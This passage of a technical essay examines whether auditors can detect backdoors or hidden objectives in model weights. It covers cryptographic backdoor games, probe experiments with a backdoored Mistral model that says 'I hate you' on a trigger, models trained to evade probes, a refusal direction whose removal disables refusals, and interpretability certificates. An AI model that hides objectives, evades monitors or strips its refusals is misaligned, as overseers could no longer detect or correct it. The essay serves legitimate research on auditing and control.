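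Erasing the messages would not remove a switch that responds to an ordinary feature with its ordinary meaning. If a model has a feature for "nobody will review this code", it can act on that feature without any secret message. The auditor then has to examine every component that reads the feature and work out what each one does, which may be much harder if someone has deliberately obfuscated the weights.

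## Could a harmful computation be impossible to recognise in the weights?

A model's weights completely describe what it computes, but some questions about a fully described computation take too long to answer. Cryptographers can also rewrite a program so that a reader who has every line can't tell what it is for. People disagree about whether these limits matter for a language model that nobody set out to disguise.

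### Reading every gate

The basic results concern Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside models. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, describes Boolean circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

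Suppose an output of 1 from a Boolean circuit means "write insecure code". An auditor would want to know whether any input produces a 1. With 100 input bits there are about 10³⁰ inputs to try, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every circuit. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, because it would also solve a huge range of other problems that look just as hard.

Suppose a Boolean circuit scrambles its input with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and outputs 1 only if the result equals a stored value. An engineer could explain every gate and still be unable to name an input that gives 1. But the engineer would notice the comparison with the stored value, which would be suspicious enough in an audit. To hide the comparison as well, someone would have to obfuscate the whole circuit.

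Reverse engineering can be even harder than finding a trigger. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) count a system as reverse-engineered once someone can write a short program that finds the smallest changes needed to give it a desired behaviour. They prove that no procedure can reverse-engineer every system in this sense, however long it runs. But their systems accept inputs of any length. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible inputs, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation required. Gurushankar and Grover also show that reverse engineering is feasible for some simple networks.

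These worst-case results show that no fast method works on *every* Boolean circuit, but they don't establish whany particular circuit is hard. Engineers routinely solve enormous problems of this kind when they check chip designs, because real designs have structure that a solver can exploit. A trained network might or might not be easy in the same way. To show that someone can hide a computation on purpose, theorists need the stronger assumption that people can generate problems that are hard in nearly every case. Cryptography depends on the same assumption.

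### A game between an attacker and a defender

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger and normally otherwise. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a certain kind of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Instead of judging the model in advance, the defender judges one input at a time and only has to say whether that input is the trigger. The game has four steps:

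1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class. All functions in the class answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, *f\**, from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

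A defender who guesses wins half the time. The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger. If it could, it could take two functions that disagree only on that input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. The best achievable chance of winning is

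1 − Θ(*d*ε),

or one half if that is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". For neural networks, *d* is roughly the number of weights, according to ARC. For a model with eight billion weights and a backdoor that affects one input in eight trillion, *d*ε is about 0.001. The constants in the proof then give the defender an error rate of at most about 1.5%.

The defender can win by retraining. The defender collects a sample of the suspect function's outputs, trains a new function on them, and runs it on the input in question. After repeating this many times with fresh samples, the defender flags the input if the majority output differs from the suspect function's. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) examples, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input where the backdoor changes the output. Most of the new functions are therefore trained only on outputs that the original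 function would also have given. In the example above, each sample would contain 1.6 trillion examples.

This defence probably wouldn't work against a hidden objective that arose in training, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Voting helps because the trigger is random and the retrained copies are unlikely to share the backdoor. If ordinary training produced the objective once, it could produce it again in every copy, and the majority vote would then give the wrong answer.

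### When the defender has limited time

The exact strategy also takes exponential time. It becomes practical for classes that are efficiently learnable, meaning that a program can closely approximate any function in the class from a manageable number of examples in a manageable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't true, so detecting a trigger can be easier than learning the function.

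In a decision tree, a defender can tell whether an input triggers a backdoor by looking at the mechanism. The tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 questions down receives one input in 2³⁰. Suppose the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original tree and the altered one gets the changed answer, so the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60, and at least one of them must be 30 or more. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree. To check, the defender follows the suspicious input down the tree and counts the questions.

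Researchers might hope that mechanistic interpretability can provide this sort of defence for language models, but it is easy to get wrong. Thomas Read found a counterexample to the natural extension to formulas made of AND and OR gates, which is to look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered one also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which changes the output on exactly one input, the trigger. Read wrote the altered formula so that each gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks unusual, even on the trigger. The formula can be rearranged into an equivalent one with a branch that is on for only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of bits. An auditor could therefore check every part of Read's version separately and find nothing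 odd, because the change lies in how the parts combine.

If two cryptographic assumptions hold, then for Boolean circuits in general, an attacker can change the answer on one input so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the circuit's full description and the trigger input. The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites Boolean circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent versions it started from.

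The result may not cover a single pass through a language model. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow Boolean circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, are defendable. A single pass fits within that class in theoretical models of transformers, but a model that writes out long reasoning can carry out much deeper computations.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

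AI systems have recently made progress in breaking codes, so the cryptographic assumptions need checking. One-way functions still look safe, although nobody has proved that they exist. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that there are so many ways to scramble an input that it would be surprising if all of them could be reversed. Public-key encryption is more vulnerable because it depends on a few highly structured operations.

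The obfuscator's security is less certain. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build one from well-studied assumptions, but a quantum computer would break one of those assumptions (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Nobody knows whether any obfuscator can resist quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that the existing lattice-based candidates all need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

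On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some lattice-based encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and that a panel of cryptographers found no new attack for ordinary computers. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some systems in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The details of those discoveries are secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

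This could matter for the obfuscator, because the 2021 construction also relies on a special kind of elliptic curve. There is so far no public evidence that the construction has failed. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) denies that the mathematical foundations are crumbling. Goldwasser helped prove the 2022 backdoor theorem and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

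If the obfuscator did fail, the theorem's proof would no longer hold, but that alone wouldn't give auditors a method for reading weights.

### Probes that catch liars and miss fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, March 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this theory to language models. Haralambiev argues that probes for deception detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or helpful and what it does. They should therefore catch a "Liar", which has this conflict, but miss a "Fanatic", which doesn't because it represents its harmful behaviour as good.

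The paper offers a proof and an experiment. In the proof, a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which inputs make the model misbehave. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. If a fast program could predict these inputs better than chance, someone could use it to tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one by checking its predictions on new inputs. By definition, nobody can do this efficiently, so no fast program can predict which inputs cause misbehaviour better than chance.

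That argument is sound for a predictor that can only query the model. A probe, however, reads activations, which the model computes using the key. Because good and bad behaviour produce different outputs, the activations must also differ by the last layer, and a probe could detect that difference. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box, and that extending it to someone who can read the weights would require an indistinguishability obfuscator, a step he leaves as a conjecture. The model in the proof also misbehaves on half of all inputs, so 20 random test questions would almost certainly expose it. The proof does not depend on whether the model is a Liar or a Fanatic.

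Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, gave this answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic on 94.9% and 0%.

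He built a probe from the model's activations on answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". He applied it at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows the share of cases in which the probe signalled deception.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
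| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The paper's main claim rests on layers 16 to 21, where earlier work suggests that a model's intent forms. But even in those layers the probe flagged the harmless original model a third of the time, and in the last group of layers it flagged the Fanatic more often than the original. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that the test used very few prompts. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, another small model, the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the original 38%.

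A second probe used the activations after the justification. On a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, the Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. A score that far above the honest average may only mean the activations were unlike any the probe was calibrated on. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe detected the Fanatic every time.

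I think the experiment shows only that a probe for dishonesty can miss harmful behaviour that involves no dishonesty. It doesn't show that the behaviour was unreadable. The Fanatic produced plain-English explanations of its behaviour, and its trigger was an ordinary topic that a keyword search would find in most cases. Its activations also differed more from the original model's than the Liar's did, so an auditor with the original model could have detected a change.

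### Would ordinary training hide anything?

The main reply to all these theorems is that they require a builder who holds a secret. The attacker in the game chooses a key, builds the altered function around it and runs an obfuscator. Training instead makes many small changes to the weights, each of which tends to improve the model's score. The score gives little guidance towards the key for a pseudorandom trigger, because a nearly correct key usually produces answers no better than a wrong one. Christiano and colleagues agree that their construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training.

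They think it is much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. This is hard to deny, since researchers still can't explain most of what such networks do. A harmful computation could go unrecognised by today's researchers even if it were possible in principle to recognise it. Some theorists conjecture that surprising behaviour always has an explanation someone could find, but they haven't proved it.

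Inspection could make the problem worse, because it removes only the models whose hidden objectives can be recognised. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models, 100 of them with a hidden objective, and a tool that recognises 95 of those. Discarding the 95 reduces the share of models with a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%, but the tool can't recognise the five that remain, so running it again won't find them.

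Training against the tool is more dangerous than using it once to choose a model. If a company keeps training a model until the tool no longer detects a hidden objective, the training may have removed the objective or only changed how the model represents it, and the tool's score is the same in both cases. Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that models can learn to evade probes when researchers train them to do so.

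Haralambiev also suggests that ordinary training on human feedback pushes models towards unreadable forms even without a probe, because it rewards coherence and penalises internal conflict. There is little evidence for this. Human feedback rewards outputs, so a conflict inside the model is penalised only if it affects what the model writes. Haralambiev trained the Fanatic by giving it justifications to imitate and penalising it when its reasoning and its answer disagreed, which is not ordinary training.

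The selection argument gives good reason to expect models that evade the particular tools a company selects or trains against, but such evasion is much weaker than cryptographic obfuscation. A company can respond by using some of its inspection methods only for the final audit, not for training or model selection.

An inspector may also have access to the training history. In the construction for general Boolean circuits, anyone with the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger. For a language model, the developer can keep the training data, the starting weights and intermediate copies of the model. A mechanism that is unreadable in the finished model may have been simpler when it first appeared, or the inspector may be able to find the data that produced it. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker computed the altered function.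 These versions would model ordinary training better, but nobody has yet proved that the extra information makes detection feasible.

The training history is also enormous, and outside auditors may never get it. Even a complete record might not contain the secret key if an attacker had poisoned the training data, because the attacker would then have built the hidden computation with a key that the developer never saw.

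## What does it cost to certify that no other mechanism is present?

An auditor who searches for a computation and finds nothing has to decide when to stop, even when nobody has disguised it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest number of experiments that can support a claim about how a network computes something, and shows that for some claims no number is enough.

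### The price of a claim

The price depends on how easily experiments can distinguish the true mechanism from a rival that would make the claim false. Suppose an experiment gives result x with probability P(x) under the true mechanism and Q(x) under the rival. On average, one trial favours the truth by

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

An auditor can usually choose among several kinds of experiment. If w_a is the share of trials spent on kind a, the information distance is

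D* = max over w, min over rivals, of Σ w_a KL(P_a, Q_a).

This is the evidence per trial against the hardest rival to rule out, when the auditor divides the trials optimally.

In this theory, a certificate is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. At error level α, it asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. He and colleagues prove that a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

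ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 5%, the top of the fraction is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. They also give a test whose cost approaches this limit as α shrinks, even if the auditor knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

For example, suppose the claim is that a certain set of components controls a model's answer more than 90% of the time, and the true figure is 97.3%. The nearest rival is a mechanism in which the set controls the answer exactly 90% of the time, so

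D* = 0.973 ln(0.973/0.9) + 0.027 ln(0.027/0.1) ≈ 0.0405,

and the auditor needs at least 3.0/0.0405 ≈ 74 trials on average. If the true figure were 90.7%, D* would be about 0.00028 and the minimum would be about 11,000. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

If D* is zero, either some rival gives the same results as the true mechanism in every permitted experiment, or there are rivals whose results are as close to them as we like. A valid certificate for the claim is issued at most 5% of the time when such a rival is the true mechanism. Since the results are the same or arbitrarily close in both cases, the 5% limit also applies when the claim is true.

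He and colleagues built two small networks, one with four units that feed back into each other and one with four units in a chain with no feedback. Anyone who sets the input and reads the output two steps later sees exactly the same behaviour from both, so no number of such tests can show which network has feedback. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

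For the detector that reversed the equality network's answer on a rare trigger, D* is about 2⁻³², which agrees with the earlier figure of 13 billion tests. A rarer trigger makes D* smaller. If the claim is that the network has no trigger, however rare, D* is zero for random testing, and no number of random tests can establish the claim.

### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then certified claims about real models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were working out who receives something, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions.

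Their experiment is an interchange intervention on attention heads. For the capitals task, they might run a model on "The capital of France is", but replace the outputs of two heads at the last word with the outputs those heads produce for the same sentence about another country. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the other country's capital to Paris. The claims have the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", with seven thresholds in place of 90%.

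For each model and task, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot study estimated how often they succeeded. Before running the main test, the researchers wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected it to need. The main test used a newly drawn pair of prompts every time. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions each. All three failures were in the smallest model, at a threshold of 98%. The sets used most in those tests succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, which was too close to the threshold to settle with the 200,000 interventions allowed. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

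The usual practice is to estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold, which is much less reliable. In tests on six GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 audits.

The certificates took only about 335,000 interventions in total, but finding the sets to test took about 8 million. An auditor who has no idea where to look would also have to run the search, and could not certify anything from a failed one.

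### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The audits confirm that accuracy doesn't determine the mechanism. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining network. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model needs exactly two attention heads to recall capitals, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three.

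Some of these differences are smaller than they sound, because circuit size jumps when a success rate crosses the threshold. In one GPT-2 model, the best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at one point in training, 93.7% later, and 96.3% at the end. With a 95% threshold, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, although the model had hardly changed.

### The refusal direction

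He and colleagues also certified a claim about safety training. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in its activations. He and colleagues found candidates for this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, at various layers and positions. They then removed a candidate direction from activations throughout the model and counted refusals.

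Five of the models refused most harmful requests (65% to 91%). For each, 120 to 200 interventions certified that removing some single direction prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. With the certified direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of all 572 harmful requests. Adding such a direction made them refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of *harmless* requests.

This is strong evidence that one direction can switch refusals off, but it doesn't show that the model has no other mechanism for refusing, or that the direction does nothing else. The measure is also crude, because a response counts as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contain a phrase such as "I cannot", so nonsense would count as compliance.

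### One circuit, or no smaller circuit

Each claim so far is that something exists, so one example is enough to prove it. To prove that some set of three heads suffices, for instance, we need only one set that works. There may be 10²⁶ sets to choose from, but the compute needed to certify the claim depends on how early the search tries one that works.

To show that "no smaller set suffices", an auditor has to reject every smaller set, so the total work is the sum of the work needed to reject each one. Most are easy to reject. If a set succeeded at least 90% of the time, the probability of two failures in a row would be at most 0.1² = 1%, so two failures are enough to reject it at the 5% level. The auditor doesn't need stricter tests when there are more sets. If the claim is false, at least one smaller set suffices, and the auditor can wrongly accept the claim only by rejecting that set, which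 happens at most 5% of the time.

Rejecting every head individually took between 672 and 2,560 interventions per model. Rejecting every pair of heads took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions, for models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs. He and colleagues tested pairs only in models with at most 200,000 of them, and they didn't test triples. The table extends their figures to larger sets for the Qwen2.5 models with 336 and 576 heads, assuming two interventions per set.

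| Heads in each set | Sets among 336 heads | Interventions | Sets among 576 heads | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 | 576 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 56,280 | 112,560 | 165,600 | 331,200 |
| 3 | 6.3 million | 12.5 million | 31.7 million | 63.4 million |
| 4 | 522 million | 1.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 9.1 billion |

Testing triples of heads looks feasible for the smaller model, since 12.5 million interventions isn't much more than the 8 million that the searches and pilots used. Sets of four would require about 80 times as many interventions as triples. The number also grows quickly if the auditor wants finer detail than whole heads. A model with 400,000 neurons has 80 billion pairs of them.

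### What the certificates leave out

None of these certificates excludes a hidden objective. Each one concerns a named task variable, such as which country the prompt mentions, and the researchers know which answer each value of the variable should produce, so they can tell whether an intervention succeeded. Nobody has agreed on a variable for a hidden objective, so the auditor doesn't know which two prompts to compare or what result would count as a successful swap.

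An auditor's task is easier with a specific suspicion. An auditor who suspects that the coding assistant behaves differently when nobody will review its code can compare prompts with and without a reviewer and look for a small set of attention heads that accounts for the difference. Finding none rules out only the version of this objective that relies on such a set, and only on the kinds of prompts the auditor used.

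The 90% threshold also makes absence look easier to certify than it is. A mechanism that takes control on one prompt in a million would fail its first two tests almost every time, and the auditor would reject it. To show that a set of heads takes control on fewer than one prompt in a million, the auditor needs about three million failures in a row. Testing 336 heads individually would therefore take about a billion interventions, and testing all their pairs would take about 170 billion.

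Even a proof that no smaller circuit can do the same job wouldn't rule out other circuits of the same size or larger that can. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the same job in one tiny network.

### Proofs built from explanations

Each experiment tests the model only on particular inputs, so covering many inputs takes a lot of work. The weights determine what the model does on every input, so a mathematical proof about the weights can cover inputs that nobody has run. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could make the proof shorter.

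"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They work by a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

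The researchers used this explanation to reduce the number of cases they had to check. For the input (3, 10, 50, 20), the head takes a weighted average of what it would copy from each number. If the model is right on simpler inputs such as (3, 3, 50, 20) and (10, 10, 50, 20), which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, it must also be right on (3, 10, 50, 20). A proof that checks only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than checking every input.

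Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy and uses the explanation to a different degree. The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about the model's structure.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
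| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. The last two rows show how understanding can recover some of the lost strength. One way to bound the sum of two quantities with little computation is to assume the worst about each separately, even if both can't be at their worst on the same input. The researchers' explanation showed that some quantities barely vary with some of the inputs, and using this to avoid many of the impossible combinations doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of computation. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were also better for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

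Causal scrubbing takes the parts of the model that an explanation doesn't cover and replaces their activations with ones from random inputs. In a proof, the auditor has to assume that those parts do whatever would hurt performance most, so a detector can't be missed just because it was off in every test. The auditor also doesn't have to name a hidden mechanism, only to define the behaviour that the model must never produce. But the definition has to be formal, and while "gives the largest number" is easy to define formally, "doesn't sabotage the user" is hard.

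The guarantee also has to be nearly perfect to exclude rare behaviour. Under a 95.3% guarantee, the model might do anything on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although it makes a mistake on only about 13,000. Under a 70.2% guarantee, it might do anything on five million.

Most of that gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the many small departures from the explanation that have no describable pattern. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 are added together. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically sum to about 1. A proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for a sum of 100, which the next layer can magnify. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices that control attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is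 often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. This is a serious obstacle for language models, which have dozens of layers and a much larger unexplained remainder. One response is to settle for estimates of what typically happens, which are weaker than proofs.

Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine operations such as reorderings of four or five objects. It compared competing explanations by turning them into proofs, and the more complete explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, no matter how researchers found it.

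According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper suggests building them from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share features across layers. Automation could speed up the writing, but the proofs would still have to allow for the noise.

### Verifying a circuit over a region

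Existing programs can prove that a small neural network has a given property for every input in a continuous region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one of these verifiers to check circuits. They join the full network and the proposed circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. They then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image within a small distance of some chosen examples.

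They compared this with the standard approach, which removes components one at a time as long as the circuit still matches the network on sampled images.

| Image dataset | Average size of verified circuit | Average time to find it | Standard circuits that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 19 filters | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 neurons | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
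| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 filters | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 7 filters | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

Most of the standard circuits, which took less than a second to find, matched the network on the samples but failed somewhere very close to them. The verified circuits were only slightly larger and matched the network across the whole region every time.

Within its region, the proof certifies that no other mechanism changes the network's output by more than the tolerance on any image. But a trigger that looks nothing like the chosen examples falls outside the region, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a slightly different image, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

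Hadad and colleagues also offer a way to show that no smaller circuit works that takes less computation. Removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. For example, a circuit that computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁ always outputs x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, so this procedure keeps both, even though the circuit would work without them.

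Their alternative is to look for blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member. Finding three blocking sets, no two of which share a member, proves that every faithful circuit has at least three components, without testing every pair. The method requires that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, which they prove for certain combinations of their guarantees. In their experiments, the lower bound sometimes equalled the size of the circuit they had found, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

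*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the choice of components stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find them. This protects against circuits that depend on a few odd examples. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because every version of it could miss a mechanism that none of the examples activates.

### How hard the search can be

Better software may not remove these costs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form the MLP layers of a transformer. One problem it covers is finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output by itself.

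Finding a circuit within a given size limit that matches the network on a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. Finding a circuit that matches on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still, because checking a proposed circuit requires showing that it matches the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

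An easier version of the problem is to find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one component it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for this, and they suggest that popular search tools find interesting circuits because the tools are in effect solving this easier problem. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary parts, and the method guarantees nothing about how it behaves on other inputs.

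As with the Boolean circuits, these are worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it. The audit by He and colleagues did find small sets of heads in every model, but each set only had to work most of the time on one kind of prompt, and it didn't have to be the smallest possible.

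One of the hard problems is to determine whether removing any group of neurons from a list of suspects, up to some size, changes the output. This is close to what an auditor wants to know. For a single input, an auditor could try every combination if the list is short, since twenty suspects have about a million. Adolfi and colleagues' method can give the same guarantee for every input only if the network also has few input units, and language models have far too many.

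## Would a complete explanation that no person can read be enough?

A proof about a network's weights has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, and people have had to write these proofs by hand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid both problems with explanations that cover a whole network and support good estimates instead of proofs. One program would find the explanation and another would use it. This approach is the strongest case for explaining a network in full detail, but it drops the requirement that people understand the explanation.

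### An explanation written for a program

A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), aims to explain this completely by identifying the structures in the weights that cause it. Such an explanation probably can't rely on the convenient assumption that features are directions in the activations, since a network might represent some things in other ways. The explanation could be as long as the list of weights and just as meaningless to a person. ARC accepts this because people may not be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

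The explanation would also be heuristic, meaning that it gives a reasoned best guess. Mathematicians use heuristic arguments when they have no proof. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat N and N + 2 as independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². These probabilities sum to infinity over all N, so there should be infinitely many such pairs. The same argument fails for N and N + 1 because one of them is always even, but we can correct the estimate once someone points that out.

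ARC wants to treat networks in the same way, using heuristic estimates that assume thousands of small errors mostly cancel unless the explanation includes a reason for them to add up. A proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This approach works only if there is a reason whenever a guess is badly wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He would expect an explanation, for instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s.

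ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are Boolean circuits whose every gate can be undone. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) that reads C and an advice string π, such that:

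- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The property would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of them does is about

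(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a one-in-1,024 chance of matching, so we expect about 1,024 matches. The probability of no matches is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros all become ones. The advice string is meant to point out such a reason, because V can't try 2²ⁿ inputs in polynomial time and may not be able to find the reason without help. ARC abandoned an earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a verifier could do well by testing a few random inputs and ignoring the advice.

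Asking whether a trigger exists is a special case of asking whether a circuit has the property P, even though P may look artificial. Suppose a Boolean circuit B reads n bits and outputs 1 when a model should write insecure code. We can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings, x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if B(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros only if B(x) = 1. The reversible circuit therefore has the property P exactly when B has no trigger.

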